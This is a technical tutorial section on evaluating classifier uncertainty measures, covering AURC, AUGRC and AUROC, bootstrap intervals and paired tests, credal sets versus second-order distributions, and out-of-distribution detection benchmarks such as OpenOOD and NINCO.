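The formula that links AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC follows from drawing two inputs at random. Let the score of the second input set the threshold, so that the system accepts everything more certain than it. Every coverage is then equally likely, and AUGRC is the chance that the first input is wrong and more certain than the second. With accuracy a, there are two ways for this to happen:

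- Both inputs are errors, which has probability (1 − a)², and the first is the more certain of the two, which happens half the time.
- The first is an error and the second is correct, which has probability a(1 − a), and the error is the more certain one, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding these gives

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − a)²

For measures A and B, AUGRC is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.286 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.060 + 0.045 = 0.105. A perfect ranking would leave only the last term, 0.045. A random ranking gives (1 − a)/2, and the worst possible value is 0.5. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that one is an error and is the more confident. That probability is twice AUGRC, because either input could be the error.

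The formula also shows that AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when two measures score the same fixed classifier, because accuracy is then equal and AUGRC depends only on AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that this applies to its own comparison and does not count AUGRC as an independent check. When a paper reports AUROC, the rejection ratio and AUGRC for several measures on one network, all three rank the measures in the same order.

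Small test sets also need care. Kuboyama (2026) notes in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that some implementations average the generalised risk at coverages 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. This adds the error rate divided by 2n, which raises 0.105 to 0.120 for the ten predictions. The added amount is the same for two measures on one classifier, but it can change the order of two classifiers with different error rates.

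### How much the choice matters on real data

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on six image datasets with 13 confidence scores, including softmax confidence, entropy and mutual information. To reduce the effect of chance in the test data, they drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, ranked the scores on each sample and averaged the ranks. The top three scores changed on five of the six datasets when they switched from AURC to AUGRC. They had used each metric to select its own training settings on validation data, but the rankings also differed when they used the same settings for both metrics.

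The paper's most detailed comparison is between two scores on CIFAR-10. One comes from Deep Gamblers, which trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. The other is the entropy of predictions averaged over Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. The Deep Gamblers score had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the dropout score had the better AURC. The Deep Gamblers network made 446 errors, and just four of them caused the first four peaks in its risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Among all 13 scores the paper ranked, Deep Gamblers was eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC.

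For both scores, the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. If the label is wrong, the classifier may well be right, yet AURC penalizes it heavily for being confident. AUGRC reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a confident error still counts about twice as much as an average one. Anyone who reports AURC should look at the ten or twenty most confident errors, which takes a few minutes.

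In these experiments, the choice of metric often changed which score ranked first. The results do not show that AUGRC ranks the right score first, because there is no separate record of which score served users better.

### The case for AURC

At any single coverage, selective risk and generalised risk rank uncertainty measures the same way, because generalised risk is selective risk times coverage. AURC weights selective risk equally at every coverage, while AUGRC weights it in proportion to coverage, so 90% coverage counts nine times as much as 10%.

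AURC averages the error rate that users of accepted predictions face. At 20% coverage, measure B accepts two predictions and one is wrong, so users face a 50% error rate, but the generalised risk is only 0.10. A system that answers everything and is wrong one time in ten has the same generalised risk. If a clinic plans to automate only its clearest fifth of scans, AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is reasonable, because those are the errors the clinic should worry about most.

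Traub and colleagues object that AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. Their toy example has 20 predictions, but ten are enough to show this. Suppose another classifier has errors at places 5, 6, 7 and 9. Its accuracy is 0.60 and its AUROC is 0.708, both lower than for measure B, yet its AURC is better, at 0.218 against 0.224. The new classifier makes no errors among its four most certain predictions, while measure B has one at place 2, so a user who needs at most 40% coverage should prefer the new classifier. Moving an error below a correct prediction in the ranking always lowers AURC. The objection holds only if AUROC defines a good ranking, which is the point in dispute.

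Ding and colleagues prove that, for two models with the same accuracy, one has a better curve everywhere in ROC space if and only if it has a better curve everywhere in risk–coverage space. This holds because when both models accept the same number of inputs, the one with fewer accepted errors has also rejected more errors and fewer correct predictions. So if one of two measures on the same classifier is better at every coverage, it also has the better AURC, AUROC and AUGRC. These summaries can disagree about the two measures only when the curves cross, as they do for A and B. A has the lower risk at 20% coverage (0 against 0.50), and B has the lower risk at 80% (0.125 against 0.25).

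*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that population AURC is the average loss with each input weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1, with a weight of 0.69 for an input of median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. The usual finite-sample AURC replaces the logarithm with the sum of 1/j derived above. It is slightly biased, but its error shrinks towards zero and is at most on the order of √(ln n / n).

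The weights at the top are again the least certain. With 1,000 test inputs, the typical error in an estimated weight is about 0.03 at the median and 0.3 at the 99th percentile.

Zhou and colleagues checked the theory by dividing the test sets of CIFAR, ImageNet and a collection of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and comparing each batch's AURC estimate with the value on the full set. The estimates got closer to the full-set value as the batches grew. The SELE score, a simpler substitute that Franc and colleagues had proposed, stayed too low, and doubling it tended to give values that were too high, so it can't replace AURC in a results table.

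AURC and AUGRC can be computed with losses other than plain errors, but AUROC in its usual form cannot. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical image segmentation, where the loss can be one minus the Dice overlap score. The loss can also be regret if there are repeated labels to estimate it from.

### What to report

The right summary depends on how much is known about the coverage at which the system will run.

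When the operating point is known, it is best to report the selective risk at that coverage, or the coverage at the highest acceptable risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific questions, gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets target risks, reports how many predictions the system can keep at each, and checks on held-out data that the risk stays within the limit. The area is a poor guide here because a method can have the better area by doing better at 50–70% coverage and still do worse at 80%, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns and found in one of its experiments.

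When the range of coverage a system will use is known, the selective risk can be averaged over that range only. If the ten-prediction system will always answer at least 60% of inputs, the average risk from 60% to 100% coverage is 0.216 for measure A and 0.191 for measure B, so B is better over this range even though A is better by AURC. A partial area also limits the weight of confident errors, since an error at place 1 now counts the same as one at place 6. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for such cases. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) restrict AURC to the low-confidence region when they use it as a training loss, because they consider the order among very confident inputs mostly meaningless. The researcher should fix the range before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards can make either A or B win.

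When the intended use is unknown, as it usually is for benchmark papers, a paper should show the full curves and say where they cross. It is enough to report accuracy and either AURC or AUGRC alongside them. AUROC can be added to separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier, but it should not be the only number reported when the classifiers differ. If AURC and AUGRC disagree, the paper should report both and identify the errors responsible, which will usually be a few near the top of the ranking.

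### Attaching intervals

The bootstrap is the simplest way to get an interval. It draws n test inputs with replacement, recomputes the summary, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 resamples, which leaves only five values beyond each end of the interval. Traub and colleagues use 500. More resamples would add little time, since computing AURC for 1,000 predictions took them about half a millisecond.

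When comparing two measures, it is better to compute both on the same resample and put the interval on the difference. The two measures often share most of their errors, so the difference varies less than either value, and checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference. Resampling repeats some inputs, which creates ties, so the code must average over tied positions.

The interval for AURC will often be wide, as it should be, because a single error can noticeably change the result. With 10,000 inputs, one error at place 10 contributes 0.0007, about a sixth of the AURC of Ding and colleagues' original network. Any given input is missing from about 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in about 26%.

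A significance test across bootstrap resamples needs more caution, because the researcher chooses the number of resamples and even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough of them. Traub and colleagues, for example, apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one score ranks consistently better, to their 500 resamples. The bootstrap interval does not keep narrowing as resamples are added.

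The bootstrap accounts only for chance in the choice of test inputs. Retraining the same network with another random seed can also change the order of the measures. Traub and colleagues averaged over five training runs on most datasets, and over ten on one. In cross-validation, the summary should be computed separately for each fold, because pooling the folds mixes scores from models with different temperatures. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) computes AURC and AUGRC within each fold of 1,000 images for this reason, and *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* warns that the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average over folds.

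You can run out of labels before the intervals become narrow. To find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, you only need to label the inputs on which they disagree. Kuboyama shows that these labels are not enough to compare AUGRC, because an error that both classifiers make still counts differently if they rank it differently. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the disagreements always determined which classifier was more accurate but never which had the better AUGRC. Even the smallest set of labels that would determine the better AUGRC, which can be identified only in hindsight, covered 56–57% of the inputs on average.

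## Comparing the measures and not the models behind them

AUARC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how the uncertainty measure ranks its mistakes. Papers that introduce a new method often train a new kind of network along with it, so a comparison with older methods mixes the two effects.

### How a better classifier can hide a worse ordering

Wang and colleagues tested CreINNs on CIFAR-10. A CreINN replaces each weight with an interval and outputs a lower and an upper probability for every class. These bounds define a credal set. The total uncertainty score is the highest entropy in that set, the aleatoric score is the lowest, and the epistemic score is the difference. They trained each kind of model 15 times. The CreINN ensemble combined five networks, and the deep ensemble combined ten ordinary ones so that both had about the same number of parameters.

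| Model | Accuracy | AUARC, aleatoric score | AUARC, epistemic score | AUARC, total score | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (plain entropy) | 81.4% | 0.950 | – | – | 0.19 |
| CreINN | 84.2% | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.2% | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.966 | 0.16 |
| CreINN ensemble | 87.3% | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.18 |

The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from their average accuracy and total-score AUARC (entropy AUARC for the standard network), using the large-test-set formula for normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

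The CreINN ensemble has a higher AUARC than the deep ensemble (0.970 against 0.966), but it is also 2.2 points more accurate. If it had closed the same share of the gap between random and perfect ordering as the deep ensemble did, its AUARC would have been about 0.972. Its higher accuracy therefore added about 0.006, and its worse ordering subtracted about 0.002. The single CreINN did worse still against the standard network, with a lower AUARC despite being 2.8 points more accurate.

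Normalising does not fully solve the problem. Ding and colleagues showed with their altered network that a classifier can improve its accuracy-adjusted scores by making extra mistakes that are easy to find, and the deep ensemble may make more of those. Because the two systems make different errors on different images, no formula applied afterwards can completely separate the measure from the classifier. Comparing the measures on the same predictions solves this.

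### Fixing the predictions

A researcher can train the predictors once, run them on the validation and test inputs, save the class probabilities from every ensemble member, and compute every measure from them. The predicted label always comes from the average of the members' probabilities, so the errors are the same for every measure and only the order of rejection changes. If the curves start at different accuracies with nothing rejected, something other than the measure has changed.

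Researchers can use the same file to compare representations. In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues compared the second-order distribution with the credal set, using the label with the highest average probability as the prediction for both. They repeated the comparison with six kinds of predictor, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and three kinds of ensemble that take less compute, because a measure may work well with one predictor and badly with another.

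Holding the measure fixed while varying the representation is harder, because a formula for a distribution does not apply to a set. The closest substitute is to compare pairs of formulas that share an idea. Mutual information, for distributions, and the entropy difference, for credal sets, are both differences between entropies. Two other measures use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each label. For a distribution, the Wasserstein measure is the smallest total distance from the members to any single label distribution. For a credal set, maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of labels. If one representation were better in itself, its measure should perform better in both pairs.

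The number of members should also stay the same. Adding a member can widen a probability interval but never narrow it, so ten dropout passes usually give a larger credal set than five.

### Total, aleatoric or epistemic

An ordinary rejection curve counts errors from all causes, but an epistemic score doesn't measure the ambiguity that causes some of them. The score is zero for the photograph on which the ensemble is unanimous, so the system would accept it early, even though each model gives its predicted label only a 50% chance of being correct.

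The CreINN results agree with this. Eleven of the models in Wang and colleagues' table had both an epistemic and a total score, and for all eleven the total score had the higher AUARC, by 0.002 to 0.029. The largest gap was for an ensemble of Bayesian networks, where the total score had an AUARC of 0.922 and the epistemic score 0.893. The aleatoric score's AUARC was always within 0.004 of the total score's. This is probably because the test images came from the same source as the training images, where the uncertainty in each member's own prediction matters more than the disagreement between members.

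The choice of score can also change which system ranks higher. The CreINN ensemble beats the deep ensemble by total score but loses to it by epistemic score (0.957 to 0.962). A paper that reported only one of these scores could therefore present either system as better.

### Building the measure from the loss

The rule in Chow's and Franc and colleagues' work, to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss first, is optimal at any fixed coverage. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, prove the matching result for the whole area under the curve, with any loss. Let c_j be the expected loss of the input in place j, with the most certain input first. The expected area is then

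(1/n) · Σ w_j · c_j, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

These are the same weights that make confident errors dominate AURC. They fall from the first place to the last, so the sum is smallest when the smallest losses get the largest weights. With three inputs whose expected losses are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, the area is 0.117 in that order and 0.292 in the reverse order. (The formula printed in the paper sorts the most uncertain inputs first, which is the reverse of what the proof requires. Anyone who implements it should follow the proof.)

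A model does not know its expected loss, so it needs an estimate. Suppose it has a second-order distribution and predicts the average, q̄. For each candidate label distribution one can compute the loss that q̄ would have if that candidate were true, and then average over the candidates. Hofman and colleagues define total uncertainty as this average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average loss that would remain if the model learned which candidate was true and predicted it. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. Each loss gives its own version of all three:

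| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | entropy of q̄ | average entropy of the candidates | mutual information |
| Brier | 1 − Σ q̄_k² | average of 1 − Σ q_k² | average squared distance between the candidates and q̄ |
| Zero-one | 1 − max q̄_k | average of 1 − max q_k | average gap between a candidate's top probability and its probability for the label that q̄ favours |

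The Brier loss sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome over all classes, where the outcome is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

To minimise the expected area under a curve of some loss, the model should therefore reject by the total uncertainty for that loss. The three totals can rank inputs differently. Suppose the average prediction for one photograph is 0.50 for "cat", 0.50 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", and for another it is 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. If these probabilities are right, the classifier will be wrong on 50% of photographs like the first and 45% of those like the second, so a researcher who plots accuracy should reject the first one sooner. But the second has the higher entropy (1.00 against 0.69) and the higher Brier total (0.60 against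 0.50), so using either measure for an accuracy–rejection curve would reject the two in the wrong order.

With only two classes, all three measures of total uncertainty put inputs in the same order, because each rises as the top probability falls towards 0.5. No binary dataset can therefore show a difference between them. Even with more classes, the difference can be small. In Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the two most likely classes together had 98.9% of the probability on average, and the three curves were very similar.

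All three totals depend only on the average prediction, so two ensembles with the same average get the same score, even if the members of one agree and those of the other don't. Rejection by total uncertainty is therefore a good test of the average prediction, but it doesn't test how well the ensemble represents its lack of knowledge beyond that average. Researchers often judge epistemic scores by their rejection curves. Hofman and colleagues consider this questionable because epistemic scores were not designed for rejection. One of their examples is *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker.

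In the later version of their work, they add that the result holds only if the estimated loss follows the real one. With a poor second-order distribution, the ranking becomes less clear and matching the loss helps less. An epistemic score could even help then. Suppose an ensemble's average confidence is 90% on two groups of inputs, but its members disagree on the second group, and its real accuracy there is only 70%. Total uncertainty doesn't distinguish the groups, but the disagreement would show which one to reject. Validation data can show whether this happens, and if it happens often, the average prediction needs correcting.

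### The three losses in experiments

Hofman and colleagues tested the matching rule with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. They trained 20 shallow trees to predict forest cover type from map data, used 10,000 test inputs and repeated the experiment three times. They drew the curve for every pairing of the three task losses with the three total scores. The matching score did best for each loss, most clearly for zero-one loss. Aleatoric and epistemic scores did worse than total scores. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where they used deeper trees to classify poker hands. They don't report the areas under these curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They also tested only one type of model on two tabular datasets.

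They then tested the epistemic scores on other tasks. In out-of-distribution detection, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to give higher scores to images from three other datasets than to CIFAR-10 images. The log version, mutual information, had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of dataset and predictor. For an ensemble tested on street-number images, the AUROC was 0.872 for log, 0.868 for Brier and 0.776 for zero-one. The zero-one version is weak here because it is zero whenever all the members favour the same label, however different their probabilities are.

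The same property helps in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. On handwritten digits, for example, Hofman and colleagues started with 100 labels and added 100 in each of 50 rounds. The zero-one epistemic score gave the lowest test error on every dataset shown in their main comparison. They explain that labelling an example is most useful when the plausible models disagree about its most likely label, and only the zero-one score is limited to that kind of disagreement.

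A different score therefore did best on each of the three tasks. Testing one measure on one task gives little evidence that it is the best measure of uncertainty.

### Credal sets against second-order distributions

In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues compared three epistemic measures for each representation. They added two measures to the four already described: label-wise variance for the distribution and the generalised Hartley measure for the credal set. The Hartley measure is roughly the average size, on a log scale, of the group of labels that the credal set leaves open. Computing it requires going through every subset of the labels, which is 1,024 subsets for ten classes and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

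They trained each of the six predictors ten times on each dataset. For every pair of measures, they tested whether one had a consistently higher AUARC over the ten runs, and counted a significant win as +1 and a significant loss as −1. A measure's score is the sum of these results against the five other measures on all six predictors, so it can range from −30 to 30. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and on images of lymph-node tissue from hospitals whose scanners did not appear in the training data.

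| Measure | Representation | AUARC, CIFAR-10 | Net wins, CIFAR-10 | AUARC, tissue from new scanners | Net wins, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | distribution | 0.9823 | 28 | 0.9683 | 30 |
| Generalised Hartley | credal set | 0.9822 | 20 | 0.9680 | 12 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | credal set | 0.9819 | 6 | 0.9680 | 12 |
| Label-wise variance | distribution | 0.9815 | −6 | 0.9669 | −6 |
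| Mutual information | distribution | 0.9807 | −18 | 0.9637 | −19 |
| Entropy difference | credal set | 0.9764 | −30 | 0.9613 | −29 |

The Wasserstein measure had the most net wins on all six rejection benchmarks, and the entropy difference had the fewest. Each representation has one measure near the top of the table and one near the bottom, so the representation alone does not determine the result. In both matched pairs, the distribution did better on rejection, but only by 0.0004 in the Wasserstein pair on CIFAR-10. In out-of-distribution detection with street numbers, the entropy difference beat mutual information, 0.780 to 0.766, and the Hartley measure scored highest of the six.

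The two entropy-based measures do badly at rejection. Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy difference depends only on the highest and lowest entropy, so credal sets of very different shapes can get the same score. The shape of the entropy curve probably matters too, because entropy changes quickly when a probability is near 0 or 1 and slowly when it is near 0.5. For example, if two models choosing between "cat" and "not cat" give "cat" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 on one photograph and 0.40 and 0.60 on another, the entropy difference is larger for the first photograph, even though the probabilities are further apart for the second.

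| Score | Members at 0.90 and 0.99 | Members at 0.40 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error if the average is right | 0.055 | 0.50 |
| Entropy difference (nats) | 0.269 | 0.020 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Interval width | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The models agree that the first photograph shows a cat but disagree about the second. Yet the entropy difference is 13 times higher for the first, and mutual information is slightly higher too, so rejecting by either measure would remove the first photograph before the second. Label-wise variance and the interval width give the opposite order. With two classes and two members, the Wasserstein measure equals the interval width.

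The tissue data have two classes (tumour or normal), and with two classes the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the interval width. Their AUARC values are identical for all six predictors, as they should be. But for the tissue from new scanners, one summary table gives them 10 and 2 net wins within the credal group. The appendix gives 6 for each, which must be correct because the two measures are equal.

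Label-wise variance is the Brier epistemic score under another name, so the two groups tested the same pair of formulas. In the rejection tests, Wang and colleagues found that label-wise variance beat mutual information on all six benchmarks. On street-number images, Hofman and colleagues found mutual information ahead by 0.004 to 0.009, while Wang and colleagues found it behind by 0.004 on average over their six predictors. Differences this small can reverse with the choice of networks.

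This study compares only epistemic scores, with no total uncertainty score for either representation, so it does not show whether the best of the six would beat the confidence of the average prediction. Any comparison on rejection should include that baseline, since it takes almost no extra computation.

Credal sets have total scores. For two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", Wang and colleagues use measures that Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker proposed in 2022. If the probability of "cat" lies between l and u, the epistemic score is u − l, the aleatoric score is the smaller of l and 1 − u, and the total score is their sum, which equals the smaller of u and 1 − l. Predicting "cat" is wrong with probability at most 1 − l, and predicting "dog" with probability at most u, so the total is the worst-case probability of error for the safer label.

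The credal total can rank inputs differently from the average prediction. Suppose seven of eight models give "cat" 0.95 on one photograph and the eighth gives 0.55, while all eight give 0.80 on another. The average prediction has a 10% chance of error on the first photograph and 20% on the second, so the zero-one total rejects the second sooner. The credal total is 0.45 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so it rejects the first sooner. If the eight models are equally likely to be right, the average gives the better order. If one dissenting model is often right about strange inputs, the credal score may do better. Comparing the two on the same saved predictions would be simple, and more informative about rejection than comparing epistemic scores.

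### Seeds and paired tests

The variation between training runs can be larger than the difference between two measures. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report an AUARC of 0.9845 for the Wasserstein measure and 0.9843 for the Hartley measure. The standard deviation over the ten runs was about 0.0012, six times the gap. The measures appear tied from these averages and deviations alone.

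Within each run, the scores of any two measures come from the same trained networks, so it is fair to compare them run by run. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two scores in each run, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. A good run raises both scores, and taking the difference cancels that shared effect. On this test, the Wasserstein measure was significantly better than each of the other five.

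A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. A gap of 0.0002 in AUARC means about two fewer errors per 10,000 accepted predictions, while the gap between the Wasserstein measure and the entropy difference is 0.0055, or 55 errors per 10,000. Each counts as one win in the tally, so net wins should always appear next to the differences. Some wins will also be due to chance, because with 30 one-sided tests for each predictor and dataset, one or two would be significant at the 5% level even if all the measures were equally good. Chance could explain a score of 3 or 4, but not −30.

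The number of runs limits how small a test's p-value can be. If one measure is better in all ten runs, the one-sided p-value is 1 in 1,024. With three runs, the smallest possible value is 1 in 8, so Hofman and colleagues' three repetitions could not have reached the 5% level on this test. Reaching it takes at least five runs, and with only five, the same measure must be better in all of them.

Repeated training doesn't account for chance in the test set, so the researcher still needs a bootstrap interval for the difference between the measures. If the inputs are related, she should resample whole groups. The tissue dataset has hundreds of thousands of image tiles cut from only 50 slides, and tiles from one slide resemble each other. Resampling single tiles would make the results look much more certain than they are.

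### Tuning on validation data

A comparison can also be unfair if the researcher tunes one method more than another. Researchers should choose settings that affect the predictions, such as the temperature, the number of dropout passes or the point at which training stops, once on validation data and use them for all the measures. Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the version of each network with the best balanced validation accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) and computed all six measures from it. If they had chosen a separate version for each measure, the errors would have differed again, and a gain in accuracy could have been mistaken for a better ordering.

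The CreINN experiments were less uniform. Wang and colleagues trained most models on one schedule, but for one Bayesian method they used its original code and settings, which included keeping the best network found during training. They started another Bayesian method from standard networks they had already trained. That method had the best AUARC in the table, which they attribute mainly to its higher accuracy after the extra training.

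Some measures have their own settings, such as a rule for excluding outlying members from a credal set. Each measure should get the same number of tuning attempts on the validation data and the same target, such as AUARC. Choosing the best of several measures is also a form of tuning. If a researcher tries six and reports the winner's AUARC on the same test set she used to pick it, the result will be slightly too high. She can choose the winner on the validation set and use the test set only once.

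### Scores of different sizes

The size of a score depends partly on conventions, even when the predictions are the same. Switching from bits to nats reduces every entropy-based score by 31%. The Wasserstein measure, as Wang and colleagues write it, sums the members' distances instead of averaging them, so counting every member twice doubles the score.

Lower scores do not mean that one method is "less uncertain" than another. It also makes no sense to apply the same threshold to both methods or to merge their scores into one ranking. A system that needs a fixed threshold needs a separate one for each measure, set using validation data.

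## Testing by out-of-distribution detection

An accuracy–rejection curve is usually computed on test inputs from the same source as the training data. A classifier in use also receives other inputs, such as a photo of an aeroplane uploaded to the cat-and-dog classifier or images from a hospital's new scanner. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an uncertainty measure gives such unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones.

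### Scoring a mixed test set

A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and uses its test images as the familiar inputs. She adds images from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs, scores every image with the uncertainty measure, and checks how well the scores separate the two groups. For this check, she only needs to know which dataset each image came from, not its class.

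The usual summary is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The unfamiliar inputs at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than three familiar ones, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all four. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.81. A tied pair counts as half.

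AUROC covers all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so papers often also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95). This is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only four unfamiliar inputs, the detector has to flag all four, which puts the threshold at 0.4. It then also flags the familiar input that scored 0.8, so the rate is 25%. A few difficult inputs can determine this rate. If the unfamiliar input at 0.4 scored 0.05 instead, AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.63, but FPR@95 would rise from 25% to 100%.

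Some papers instead count the familiar inputs as the positive cases. Their false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the example, accepting all four familiar inputs also means accepting the unfamiliar ones at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the rate is 75% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same either way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 40 detection methods, counts the unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. False-positive rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

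A detector's usefulness depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but AUROC and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 10% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,990, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

### Choosing the unfamiliar inputs

The result depends heavily on the out-of-distribution dataset, because photographs are easier to tell from handwritten digits than from other photographs. Benchmarks therefore separate near sets from far sets. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also contain a visibly different kind of image. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other kinds of objects, as near sets, and handwritten digits, house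 numbers, textures and scenes as far sets.

ImageNet has 1,000 very diverse classes, so its out-of-distribution test sets could not be divided into near and far by meaning. They were grouped by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for existing detectors", and the gap between near and far results there comes partly from the grouping.

The table shows some of their AUROC values. Softmax confidence is the highest class probability. The two distance scores measure how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal features. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score.

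| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the four methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere, so a new measure that does best on one pair of datasets may be beaten on another. Far sets are not always easier than near ones. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence reached 0.803 on the near sets and 0.778 on the far ones.

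Zhang and colleagues' protocol also forbids choosing settings on the test images, as several earlier papers had done. It provides separate unfamiliar images for validation, from classes that do not appear in the test. Methods that train on examples of unfamiliar inputs must take them from a third set of classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, these training classes overlapped with the test classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues also left out two older test sets because a detector could succeed by detecting obvious processing artefacts in the images.

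The researcher must also decide which kinds of difference should count as out-of-distribution. An aeroplane has no correct label in a cat-and-dog classifier, but a blurred dog or a cartoon dog is still a dog. Researchers call a new class a semantic shift and a change in appearance a covariate shift. Most benchmarks test for new classes. Zhang and colleagues add a "full-spectrum" version in which corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and newly collected ImageNet images all count as familiar, so a detector is penalised for flagging them. All current approaches performed much worse on this version.

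Flagging the blurred dog wastes a reviewer's time if the classifier still recognises the dog, but prevents an error if it doesn't. A detection test scores the flag the same way in both cases, because the score doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

The unfamiliar set often contains objects from the classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) took 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet and looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After setting aside unclear images, they found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. The share was low for only two sets, iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%). Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet.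 In other images, the ImageNet object is incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife.

This contamination penalises better classifiers. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which the test counted as a failure. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so the test scored it as correct.

Mislabelled images also limit the best possible AUROC. Suppose a share c of the supposedly unfamiliar images are really familiar and score like other familiar images. A perfect detector would correctly rank every pair of a familiar and a truly unfamiliar image, but on average only half the pairs with a mislabelled image, so its AUROC would be 1 − c/2. For SSB-hard, one of the two near sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, this gives 0.79. If the other set is clean, a perfect detector would average about 0.90 on the two, so ASH's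 0.782 is closer to the limit than it looks.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built the other near set, NINCO, as a remedy. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. An image qualifies only if no ImageNet object is visible, even in the background. Some users would want a less strict rule. A photograph of a flying fox in front of some oranges counts as familiar because ImageNet has a class for oranges, although the classifier was not trained on flying foxes. Another cleaned set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

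People who build their own test sets can make a worse mistake, which is to treat a class as unfamiliar when the model has trained on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents with memos as the unfamiliar class and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detector flagged documents far from the model's training data, but the test memos were in that data, so they looked more familiar than new documents of the other classes. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

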